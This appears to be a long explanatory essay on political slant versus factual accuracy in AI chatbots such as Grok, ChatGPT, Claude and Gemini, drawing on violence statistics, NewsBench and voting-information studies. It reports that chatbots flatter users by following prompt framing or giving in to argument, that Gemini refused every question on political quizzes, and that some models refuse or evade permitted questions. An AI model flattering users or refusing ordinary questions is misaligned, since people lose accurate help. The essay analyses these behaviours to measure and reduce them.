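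Right-wing extremists also account for more deaths than left-wing ones in other counts. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes 195 murders between 1975 and 2025 to right-wing terrorists and 68 to left-wing ones. That leaves out the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which would add 168 to the right-wing total. Since 2008, the ratio of right-wing to left-wing murders has been 3.5 to 1. Four researchers separately classified the killers' ideologies and agreed 95.7% of the time. Cato also cites a 2024 report from a Justice Department research agency, which counted 520 murders by right-wing extremists since 1990 and 78 by left-wing ones.

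Individual cases are still open to dispute. The ADL linked all 13 extremist killings it identified in 2024 to the right. CSIS counts the shooting of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson that December as a left-wing attack, so the two evidently treated it differently. Cato warns that the numbers are so small that a single attack could reverse the balance between left and right.

### The figures for 2025 and 2026

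The conservative activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025, after the CSIS count ended. In *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US*, Zoschak and Keneally (2026) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, counted 74 attacks and foiled plots over the whole year, with 50 deaths. They linked seven incidents, including Kirk's killing, to causes traditionally associated with the left, up from two in 2024.

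They didn't add up a right-wing total, but their list includes four incidents that most people would call right-wing, three of them white supremacist and one by an attacker opposed to abortion and LGBTQ people. Two school attackers had also engaged with neo-Nazi ideology, but the researchers classified those attacks as nihilistic because the attacks didn't advance a white supremacist goal. Counting them would bring the right-wing total to six. Another 32 incidents had no clear motive, so the left's lead in 2025 could easily depend on how researchers classify a few attackers.

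Just Security's *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* similarly objects that the CSIS count rests on a handful of cases and leaves out some right-wing ones. HSToday's *The Left-Wing Threat*, based on 556 far-left cases, concludes that the evidence fits neither a simple surge nor a simple decline.

CSIS has since published a 2025 total of 40 attacks and 31 deaths across all ideologies, according to WaterISAC's *Center for Strategic and International Studies*. Zoschak and Keneally counted 39 attacks but 50 deaths. For 2026, WaterISAC reports at least four violent extremist attacks in the United States after American military action in Iran began on February 28. That figure doesn't separate left from right, so we can't use it to tell which side has carried out more attacks this year.

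The Carnegie Endowment's *Political Violence in the U.S.* (2026) reports that the left was responsible for most political violence in the 1960s and 1970s, and that violence from the right rose steeply after 2015. Since the 2024 election, it finds, right-wing violence has fallen while left-wing violence has risen from a very low level. Carnegie considers "which side" the wrong question, partly because many attackers now mix ideologies.

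### Which answer the evidence supported

Grok's June answer was correct on both incidents and deaths for the period in the question. The figures CSIS published three months later include fewer left-wing incidents and more deaths from right-wing attacks than Grok's, but the direction is the same. Some of the difference may come from changes in method, since CSIS's *U.S. Terrorism Incidents Dataset* (2026) warns that its current data may not reproduce earlier figures.

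Grok's May answer wasn't false, but it could have given a conclusion. All statistics on this subject involve judgment calls, but a libertarian think tank and a Justice Department agency both find several times as many deaths from right-wing attacks as from left-wing ones. Given that agreement, a demand for "neutral statistics" is a poor reason to give no answer.

The July answer was wrong. It would have been right about incidents in the first half of 2025, but the question covered the period since 2016.

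A wider definition of violence might support Grok's answer. These counts leave out most rioting, and including every fire and assault during the 2020 protests could change the number of incidents. The number of deaths probably wouldn't change much. Cato looked at the 19 most prominent homicides in those riots and found that the dead were mainly looters shot by police or property owners, or victims of ordinary crimes. Grok could have used a wider definition, but its answer would have needed to include that definition, because the usual one gives the opposite result.

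So the correction went too far on this question, but that doesn't show that the July prompt made Grok less accurate overall. Musk drew attention to the June answer because he disliked it, and the July prompt may have improved answers that nobody posted about. Finding out would require testing many questions.

### NewsBench

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, published in May 2026, describes a much larger test that measured accuracy and slant in the same answers. Forum AI gave 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and collected 12,542 answers on politics, foreign affairs, the economy, healthcare, education and consumer questions.

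Experts from both parties, including former cabinet officials, economists and journalists, helped define what counted as a good answer. Forum AI then adjusted AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time, and used them to grade every answer for factual accuracy, neutrality and quality of sources.

| Chatbot | Answers with a factual error | Direction of neutrality failures | Direction on election prompts |
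|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | left 16 times as often as right | 92% left |
| Gemini | 25% | left 5 times as often as right | 90% left |
| Claude | 41% | left 13 times as often as right | 100% left |
| Grok | 43% | right 4 times as often as left | 76% right |

Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that about 30% of chatbot answers contained at least one factual error and almost a quarter failed a neutrality check. The error rate was nearly 36% for answers about elections.

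ChatGPT's neutrality failures went left more consistently than any other chatbot's failures went in one direction, yet its answers had the fewest errors of the four. Claude's failures went left almost as consistently, but its answers contained errors more than four times as often. Claude and Grok had nearly the same error rate but leaned in opposite directions. The direction of a chatbot's lean was therefore a poor guide to how often it was wrong.

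The ratios show which way the failures lean, but not how many there are. A chatbot with 16 left-leaning failures and one right-leaning failure has the same ratio as one with 1,600 and 100, although the second is slanted far more often. ChatGPT has the most lopsided ratio of the four, but it isn't necessarily slanted the most often.

Forum AI also writes that the pattern "hardened" on election prompts, but its figures support this only for Claude and Gemini. The left-leaning share of ChatGPT's failures fell from 94% overall (a ratio of 16 to 1) to 92% on election prompts, and the right-leaning share of Grok's fell from 80% to 76%.

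The table covers too few chatbots to show that lopsidedness makes a chatbot accurate. Ranking the four from most to least lopsided gives the same order as ranking them from fewest to most errors, except that Claude and Gemini switch places. But even if the two measures were unrelated, there would be a one-in-six chance of a match at least this close, because four of the 24 possible orders match this well or better.

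### What kind of errors they were

Most of the errors Forum AI describes have no obvious political direction. On finance and markets, where 43% of Claude's answers and 37% of Grok's failed, typical mistakes were a stock price off by a few dollars or a date off by a day. Claude attributed two quotes from Adelita Grijalva to Representative Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier. In the formula for slant and error, these are random errors.

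A few errors look more political. In a comparison of childcare costs, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all exaggerated how far the United States differs from other countries by overstating American costs, understating foreign ones or misreading international benchmarks. These errors suit a left-wing argument, and all three chatbots lean left, so their slant could have caused the errors. They could also be a coincidence or come from a misleading source that all three used.

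Grok's answer was that US assessments had found no effective Iranian navy, air force or advanced air defenses still operating, although public reporting described all three as degraded. One example can't show whether a political slant caused the error. Forum AI's announcement doesn't give the share of errors that favored each side, which is the most important number for judging a change of slant.

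Good sources didn't guarantee accuracy either. Claude had the best average score for source quality but made a factual error in 41% of its answers.

### Why comparing companies doesn't isolate tuning

ChatGPT and Grok differ in their political tuning, but also in their underlying models, training text, search tools and writing style. Any of these differences could explain why one makes fewer mistakes.

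Answer length could matter a great deal, because NewsBench counts an answer as wrong if it contains at least one error, so a chatbot that makes more claims has more chances to fail. Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong. An answer with 5 claims then has a 10% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.98⁵), and one with 25 claims has a 40% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵). These figures are close to ChatGPT's and Claude's, even though the example assumes that every claim is equally reliable. The real chatbots' answers may not differ this much in length, but the example shows how a large gap could arise without any difference in politics or knowledge.

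Even a fair comparison of chatbots wouldn't be enough for a company to decide what to do, because the average squared error is s² + v, where s is the slant and v is the variance of the random error. For example, a chatbot with a slant of 2 and a variance of 1 has an error of 5, while one with a slant of 1 and a variance of 9 has an error of 10. The more slanted chatbot is more accurate, but removing its slant would also improve it more. Its error would drop from 5 to 1, while the other's would drop only from 10 to 9.

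Forum AI also has an interest in the results. It owns the judging technology, promotes it as far better than ordinary language models at matching experts, and wants to build a testing system that AI companies will trust. Alarming results help make the case for such a system. That's a good reason to check the results against someone else's test, though it isn't evidence that they're wrong. The judges also disagreed with the experts' consensus 14% of the time. That makes the two-point gap between Claude and Grok too small to mean much, but it's unlikely to explain the gap of more than 30 points between ChatGPT and either of them.

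### Questions from voters

ISD ran such a check in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), asking six models about voting rules in ten states in June 2026, in English and Spanish. The researchers first compiled full answers from official sources, then had seven analysts code the models' responses with help from a language model. An answer passed only if it was accurate, current and complete enough for a voter to act on.

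In English, GPT-5.5 passed 89% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, Grok 4.3 66%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 64%, DeepSeek V4 Pro about 63% and Meta's Muse Spark 61%. Each score comes from 150 answers, so the differences among the last four could be chance. The order is nearly the same as in NewsBench, with OpenAI first, Google second, and Claude and Grok close together. The two tests used different questions and judges, so the accuracy ranking probably isn't just a product of Forum AI's methods.

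The study measured accuracy, not slant, and the typical errors it found again had no political side. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. All the models except Gemini gave an outdated deadline for fixing a mismatched signature in Arizona. Every model, in at least one language, gave the false answer that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot solely for a missing or wrong date, a rule a court had ended in 2025. Moving the models left or right would not have supplied the missing information about that ruling.

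Answer quality varied widely by language and by whether the model cited sources. In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish, mostly because the Spanish answers left out details. Only about a third of the answers that cited no sources were complete, and the model probably hadn't searched the web for those. A company that wants fewer errors about voting would do better to improve search and Spanish answers than to change the model's political slant.

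The researchers also asked the models leading questions containing false or misleading claims about subjects such as noncitizen voting, voting machines and mail-ballot fraud. The models refuted 91% of the English claims overall. None accepted more than 4%, including Grok, even though many of the claims are popular on the right and a right-slanted model might be expected to accept them. On a question about ballot harvesting (collecting and returning other people's ballots) in North Carolina, only Grok refuted the claim.

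So a model can lean right in its arguments and still reject false claims that appeal to the right. This result may not hold for the public version of Grok, because the researchers used an API that may not include the instructions xAI gives that version. The claims were also mostly well-known ones that journalists had already checked, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn that models may do worse on new or local rumors.

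### Does accuracy itself lean left?

Some people have a simpler explanation for most models' left lean, which is that the facts favor the left. If they're right, pushing a model to the center would make it less accurate. The best-known evidence is a 2024 experiment by Fulay and colleagues, in which reward models trained to score true statements higher also scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of 12 cases.

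The 12 cases came from training models of three sizes on each of four sets of true and false statements. One set covered science facts, one covered Wikipedia facts, one had questions designed to elicit false answers, and one had 4,000 very obvious facts and falsehoods that language models had written. The lean usually grew with model size. Even the largest model had only 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is small by current standards.

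The results for individual topics fit poorly with the idea that truth leans left. Each topic's lean is the paper's overall effect plus its effect for that topic. The models preferred the right-leaning statement on the death penalty by 0.15 points and on taxes by 0.03, and the left-leaning statement on labor unions by 0.23 and on climate change by 0.07. If the models were responding to facts, climate change should show one of the largest leans, because it is the topic on this list where scientific evidence most clearly favors one side's usual claims. The lean on unions, where the dispute is mostly about values, was more than three times as large.

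Political content in the training statements can't easily explain the lean. That content, which included 35 science examples about climate change, made up only about 2% of one set and less than 1% of the others even before the researchers removed it.

Style could explain part of the lean. For example, false statements and right-leaning ones might both contain more words like "not". To test this, the researchers trained a very simple model that uses only runs of three words. It showed a similar lean on the set of obvious facts, so style may explain the result there. On the other three sets, its results had no clear relationship to the lean of the full models.

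One remaining possibility is that the models had learned from earlier training text that factual, encyclopedic writing and left-leaning opinions often appear together. Rewarding factual writing could then also reward left-leaning opinions, much as GPT-4.1 picked up opinions on criminal justice from answers about economics. Another is that GPT-3.5, which wrote all the political statements, made the left-leaning ones sound more factual, although the researchers told it to keep each pair similar in style and length.

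Another limit is that the experiment measured only which political statements the models scored higher. It did not measure whether training for truth made a chatbot's political answers more accurate or moved them left.

The later results from NewsBench don't support a strong link between accuracy and leaning left either. ChatGPT had a low error rate, but Claude made far more errors and its failures leaned left almost as consistently as ChatGPT's. On the question about political violence, the accurate answer pleases the left if the measure is deaths since 2016 and the right if it is incidents in the first half of 2025.

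### The missing experiment

None of these tests counted a single model's factual errors before and after a change in its slant. The New York Times came closest by keeping the same model and changing the prompt, but it used survey questions, many of which have no correct answer.

A direct test would need factual questions with well-established answers, half of them pleasing to the left and half to the right. People from both parties could sort the questions by saying which answers they would like to be true. The two sets would have to be equally difficult, or a difference in difficulty would look like slant. The two facts about political violence would make a good pair.

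The tester would ask the same questions before and after the tuning, with the same search settings and the same limit on length, and check the answers against a key written in advance. If L is the percentage of correct answers where the truth pleases the left, and R is the percentage where it pleases the right, then:

accuracy = (L + R) / 2

slant in the errors = L − R

The invented results below show why the tester needs both numbers. The model starts out more accurate on facts that please the left, and the company then tunes it to the right.

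| | L | R | Accuracy | Slant in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 90% | 70% | 80% | 20 points left |
| Tuning corrects the model | 90% | 86% | 88% | 4 points left |
| Tuning reverses the slant | 70% | 90% | 80% | 20 points right |
| Tuning makes both sides worse | 72% | 72% | 72% | none |

A company that measured only slant would choose the last row, where the model is perfectly balanced but wrong more often than before. If it measured only accuracy, it couldn't tell the first row from the third.

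The test would have to be fairly large. If the two rounds of answers are independent, it would need about 1,000 questions for one side to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 75% on that side. Asking the same questions both times should reduce that number, because most answers won't change.

It would also help to include a version of the model that the company had told to follow the evidence, without mentioning politics. If that version became as much more accurate as the one pushed to the right, there would be no reason to credit the improvement to the rightward push.

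Outsiders could already run much of this on Grok with the prompts that xAI publishes. They could test fine-tuning on models they can train themselves, as Graham and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. They would find it harder to measure the effect of xAI's own training, because only xAI has copies of Grok from just before and after each round.

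## Should tuning aim at neutrality, balance or evidence?

Tuning should aim at evidence where a question has a factual answer, and at even-handedness where the answer depends on values. Most political questions involve both, so a company can't sort its test questions into factual ones and value-based ones. People also disagree about whose evidence counts, which views should be considered, and whether a model can be neutral at all.

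### Facts, values and what people want

Andrew Hall, the Stanford researcher who helped measure how slanted Americans find AI models, makes a similar division. In Free Systems, he argues that a model should lay out the trade-offs when the evidence is mixed or values conflict. It should also describe each major view well enough that its supporters would accept the description, a standard known as the Ideological Turing Test. When the evidence is overwhelming, the model should give a plain answer. Hall admits that it's very hard to decide when a question is settled and wants companies to publish how their models handle this.

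His survey supports describing all sides on questions of value, since Democrats, Republicans and independents all preferred unslanted answers. But *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites other studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views. Both findings could be true, because someone rating an answer in a survey may want something different from someone chatting about their own opinions. Even if people prefer a both-sides answer, it may not be accurate.

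Rules that require balance can backfire too. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. As Hall recounts, critics complained that stations avoided such issues so they wouldn't have to give time to everyone. Google may have made a similar choice with Gemini, which refused every question on the Brookings quizzes.

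Ceren Budak, who studies technology and political polarization at the University of Michigan, worries more about harm than neutrality, especially harm to people who are already vulnerable. "Neutrality is only one of the values that we actually care about," she told Schaul. An answer could be neutral between the parties and still be harmful, for instance if it treated the persecution of a minority as an open question.

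The left and right also disagree about what counts as harm. Gemini's answer about misgendering and nuclear war shows what can happen when a model applies one rule about harm without weighing anything else. Budak also wants companies to disclose their values so that users know what they are using. Companies can do this without everyone first agreeing on those values.

### Why full neutrality is out of reach

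Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can be completely neutral. No point between left and right is neutral, because moderate views are political too. Silence isn't neutral either, since it helps whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality depends on values such as tolerance. Neutrality is also technically difficult because a model's answers vary, so one that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

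*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible. Suppose a chatbot gives everyone the same accurate instructions for registering to vote. The procedure is neutral, but if most people who ask support one party, that party benefits. To cancel that benefit, the company would have to give some people worse help.

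Fisher and colleagues still think companies should try, because a model can be more or less neutral. They describe eight ways to get closer:

| Approach | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user gets no help |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no direct answer | The user may be confused or take a fact as an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Answers get long, and weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
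| Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | It can't adapt to the user |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's slant | Users see fewer opposing views |
| System transparency | The company discloses the model's slant and where it comes from | The slant remains |
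| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different known slants compete | Users get contradictory answers, and some models may be unsafe |

A company can't use all of these at once. A model that mirrors each user's slant, for example, doesn't treat all users alike.

The researchers then checked which approaches four models used. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time. The researchers also asked 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They thought a model should answer these directly, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time. So even people who recommend balance can think a model presents several views too often. The percentages are rough, because GPT-4o labeled the answers, including its own, and a human check of a small sample found only 75% agreement.

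Not everyone accepts that declaration as common ground. Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist who helped the White House define "woke AI", objects in City Journal that Anthropic drew Claude's values partly from the declaration and partly from critical race theory. He thinks this explains why many people consider Claude the most left-wing model.

Rufo agrees with Fisher and colleagues on one point when he writes that every AI company has to choose a set of values. If that's true, the "ideological neutrality" in Trump's order is also a choice of values.

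### Both sides of a war of conquest

When the Washington Post asked AI models about using the US military to conquer territory for resources, only Gemini gave an argument in favor, which was that expansion could strengthen the economy. This case is a good test of balance as a goal, because Gemini took the same both-sides approach that seems fair for a question about the electoral college.

Where the evidence favors one side, a both-sides answer can create false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) explains that false balance often comes from a fair-minded wish to let the audience decide, and that interest groups exploit this. It quotes a tobacco executive who wrote that "doubt is the best means of competing with the body of fact". It also cites research in which false claims swayed people even when a fact-check accompanied them.

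Part of the conquest question is factual. International law bans wars of conquest, and whether one would make the country richer depends on the costs of fighting, occupation and lost trade as well as the value of the resources. The rest is moral, but hardly any common moral view allows a country to kill people and take their land for profit. If an answer gives one economic argument for conquest and one moral argument against it, a reader could easily conclude that the two are about equally strong.

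Mentioning the argument for conquest isn't the mistake, because people would need to know a government's reasons if it were considering such a war. A model could include those reasons and still show how strong they are: "Such a war would break international law and kill many people. Some argue captured resources would strengthen the economy, but fighting and occupation could cost more than they yielded." This answer is 29 words, within the Post's limit of 30.

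The formula for slant and error shows when balance is a good policy. Suppose a model answered every question about the imaginary country by landing exactly halfway between left and right. Each answer would then miss by the strength of the evidence, from 1 to 5 points, and the average squared error would be:

(1² + 2² + 3² + 4² + 5²) / 5 = 11

The balanced model's overall error is slightly lower than the slanted models' 13.45 but higher than the 7.2 of the model with no slant. Its squared error is only 1 on the closest questions, where the evidence is weak, but rises to 25 where the evidence is overwhelming. Balance is therefore a sensible default when nobody knows much, but it produces larger errors as the evidence improves.

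*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested several models with users who doubted a scientific consensus and found, contrary to expectation, that false balance wasn't the main failure. A company that tells its model to present both sides of everything may create a greater risk of false balance than a skeptical user does.

### Whether the consensus is slanted

Defenders of anti-woke tuning object that "follow the evidence" usually means "follow the sources that experts and journalists trust". If those sources are slanted, a model that follows them faithfully will be slanted too.

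Larry Sanger, a cofounder of Wikipedia and now one of its best-known critics, says its list of sources excludes dozens of conservative outlets, according to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy site. He argues that if only those outlets defend the commentator Tucker Carlson, Wikipedia's article about him will contain no defense, and its editors "will call the article about you neutral". The article would then be one-sided even if every editor followed the rules.

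David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, called Wikipedia "hopelessly biased" and warned that AI companies train their models on it, according to The Daily Beast. The foundation that runs Wikipedia has said that every large language model is trained on the site, and that it is almost always the largest source of training data. In Silent Lunch's *A Brief Example of the Problem With Wikipedia and LLMs*, Gemini and ChatGPT favored natural spillover, the jump of a virus from animals to people, while Grok, which didn't use Wikipedia for this question, was less certain. Gemini and ChatGPT changed their answers after the writer argued with them, but chatbots often give in to pressure, so the changes don't show that their first answers were wrong.

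The most serious evidence concerns research itself. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) studied 158 researchers in 71 teams who had used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. Before the analysis, half of the researchers said they wanted looser immigration laws, and fewer than one in ten wanted stricter ones.

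Of more than 1,200 statistical models, over half showed no clear effect of immigration on support for social welfare programs, a quarter showed a negative effect, and 17% showed a positive one. Borjas and Breznau concluded that teams tended to choose methods that pushed the results towards their own politics. This bias was small on average, but only teams with strong views used the most extreme combinations of methods. In an essay for a general audience, Breznau and Borjas warn that a scientific consensus can be biased if most researchers on a subject lean the same way.

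Auspurg and Brüderl dispute this result in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*. They reproduced the numbers but found that a coding error had left out 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradicted the conclusion. When they corrected the error, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. Researchers' politics could still influence their findings, but this experiment is now weak evidence that they do.

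There are also good replies to the argument about Wikipedia. White (2025) points out that AI companies don't have to train on it. They would struggle to replace it, though, and even xAI's alternative began with a lot of text copied from Wikipedia. DiResta argues that Wikipedia's rules on sources are at least public. She prefers methods that require opponents to agree, such as Community Notes on X, where a correction appears only if contributors with different perspectives support it.

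Her own test of Truth Social's chatbot shows why agreement between opponents matters, since a claim is more credible when even sources that would prefer it to be false report it. The chatbot cited almost nothing but conservative outlets, yet when she asked whether the 2020 election was stolen, it answered no, because the Fox News articles it relied on acknowledged that it wasn't.

Some conservatives also doubt the remedy. The Blaze argues that removing a model's safety training won't reveal an objective model underneath, because much of the slant comes from sites such as Reddit. It also argues that making a model more objective is very hard.

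Swapping one set of sources for another will change a model's answers. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models neutrally worded questions on 107 debatable issues and added arguments written by people for one or both sides. An authoritative source could easily sway the models, and Grok 3 was the most easily swayed, with a score 39.2% above the median. But most of these issues have no correct answer, so a change in a model's position doesn't show that the new sources are better.

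The argument about slanted sources therefore justifies checking claims against a wider range of evidence, including sources from the other side, but not presuming that one group of sources is wrong, as xAI told Grok to do with the media.

### Candor and provocation

People who like "politically incorrect" answers often value them as candid, and some are. A candid model states what the evidence supports, whichever side dislikes it. By that standard, Grok's most candid answer on political violence was its June 2025 answer, which Musk wanted to fix.

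The figures on political violence give four claims that separate candor from provocation. The last column describes an invented model that tries to offend progressives:

| Claim | Supported? | Unwelcome to | Candid model | Provocative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing attackers have killed more people since 2016 | yes | the right | states it | leaves it out |
| Left-wing attacks outnumbered right-wing ones in early 2025 | yes | the left | states it | states it |
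| Left-wing attackers have killed more people since 2016 | no | the left | rejects it | states it |
| Left-wing attackers have killed nobody since 2016 | no | the right | rejects it | rejects it |

The provocative model gets two of the claims right, and someone who saw only those answers might admire its honesty. A model that refuses to judge never states a falsehood here, but it also leaves out both true claims. Gemini failed this way when it wouldn't say whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm.

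Blunt answers that go beyond the evidence can please either side. Forum AI gives several examples from its NewsBench test. Asked about political corruption, ChatGPT first declined to call anyone legally corrupt without a conviction, then named Trump as "the clearest top case". Grok speculated that differences in interests and "cognitive profiles" explain most of the gender gap in entry to tech jobs. Asked about wealth and fairness, Gemini linked wealth to "decreased empathy", but Grok, given a similar prompt, called the idea "mostly a stereotype driven by envy".

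Research bears on all of these questions, and a candid answer could include findings that offend someone, but it would also need to show how strong those findings are. A company that wants candor could tell its model to state well-supported claims even if users, journalists or the company's owner would dislike them. Unlike an instruction to be "politically incorrect", this one doesn't imply which side to offend.

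### Telling a correction from a swap

An audit could show whether a company has corrected a distortion or replaced it with the opposite one. Besides the before-and-after test of factual questions, the audit would use pairs of prompts with opposite framing and count refusals of left-leaning and right-leaning requests separately.

NewsBench includes a pair of prompts on voter ID laws, one stating that these laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever framing it received. Grok took the right-wing side both times. Claude and Gemini engaged with each framing without endorsing either.

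To separate ChatGPT's failure from Grok's, a tester could score each answer from −1 (endorses the left-wing side) to 1 (endorses the right-wing side). If p is the score after the right-leaning prompt and q the score after the left-leaning one, then:

slant = (p + q) / 2

effect of framing = (p − q) / 2

Forum AI didn't publish scores like these, but its descriptions correspond roughly to the following:

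| Chatbot | "Protect democracy" | "Threaten democracy" | Slant | Effect of framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grok | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ChatGPT's answers average out to exactly neutral, although both took a side. ChatGPT and Grok would look the same if tested with only the first prompt, and like opposites with only the second. ChatGPT's problem is that it follows the user, and moving it to the right wouldn't fix that.

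A model can be right to give the same answer to both prompts. If one had claimed that the earth is round and the other that it is flat, a good model would say both times that it is round. Voter ID is a suitable topic because whether the laws protect democracy depends partly on how someone weighs security against access to voting. But the laws' effects on fraud and turnout are factual matters, and a model should report the same findings whichever prompt it gets.

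One pair of prompts proves very little. Claude passed this one, but all of its one-sided failures on NewsBench's election prompts leaned left. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and requested essays, stories and jokes as well as opinions. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness on that test, slightly above both Claude models, although most of Grok's one-sided failures in NewsBench leaned right.

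A total refusal rate can also hide a slant. Llama 4 refused 9% of Anthropic's prompts, or about 243 out of 2,700. That total would be the same whether the refusals were split evenly between the two sides or all fell on one.

The following invented results show what a correction and a swap would look like:

| Measure | Before | After a correction | After a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant on paired prompts | 0.4 left | 0.1 left | 0.4 right |
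| Correct answers where the truth pleases the left | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Correct answers where the truth pleases the right | 75% | 88% | 90% |
| Left-leaning requests refused | 2% | 2% | 9% |
| Right-leaning requests refused | 9% | 2% | 2% |

A correction improves the model where it was weak without making it worse elsewhere, while a swap reverses its scores on the two sides. Real results would probably be less clear, so the tester should decide in advance how large a loss on either side would count as a failure. The tester would also need to ask each question several times, because models' answers vary.

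### What such an audit would miss

Paired prompts can reward false balance. Suppose one prompt asks for an essay arguing that vaccines cause autism and the other for an essay arguing that they don't. A model that wrote two equally persuasive essays would score high for even-handedness, although the first essay would be false. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate, but none of the test's three measures checks this. The audit's factual questions would help, but only on the subjects they cover.

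Someone also has to decide which questions are settled. If the people who write the answer key share a slant, a model with the same slant will look accurate in the audit. Including people from both parties makes this less likely, but they may leave out questions they can't agree on, which are often the ones users care about most.

Web search can also change the results. OpenAI left it out of its bias test because separate systems find and select the sources. Triedman and Shmatikov found that Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time and on sanctuary cities 68.9% of the time, but refused far less often when the prompt included any arguments, even balanced ones. Refusal rates measured without search may therefore be misleading for apps that search the web before answering.

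Anthropic's test also covers only single answers to short prompts, mostly about American politics. It can't detect a model whose answers start out even-handed but shift toward the user's view after ten minutes of argument. Its pairs of left and right prompts leave out views that belong to neither side. Companies could also train their models on published test questions. Testers could prevent this by keeping some questions secret, but then outsiders couldn't check whether those questions were fair.
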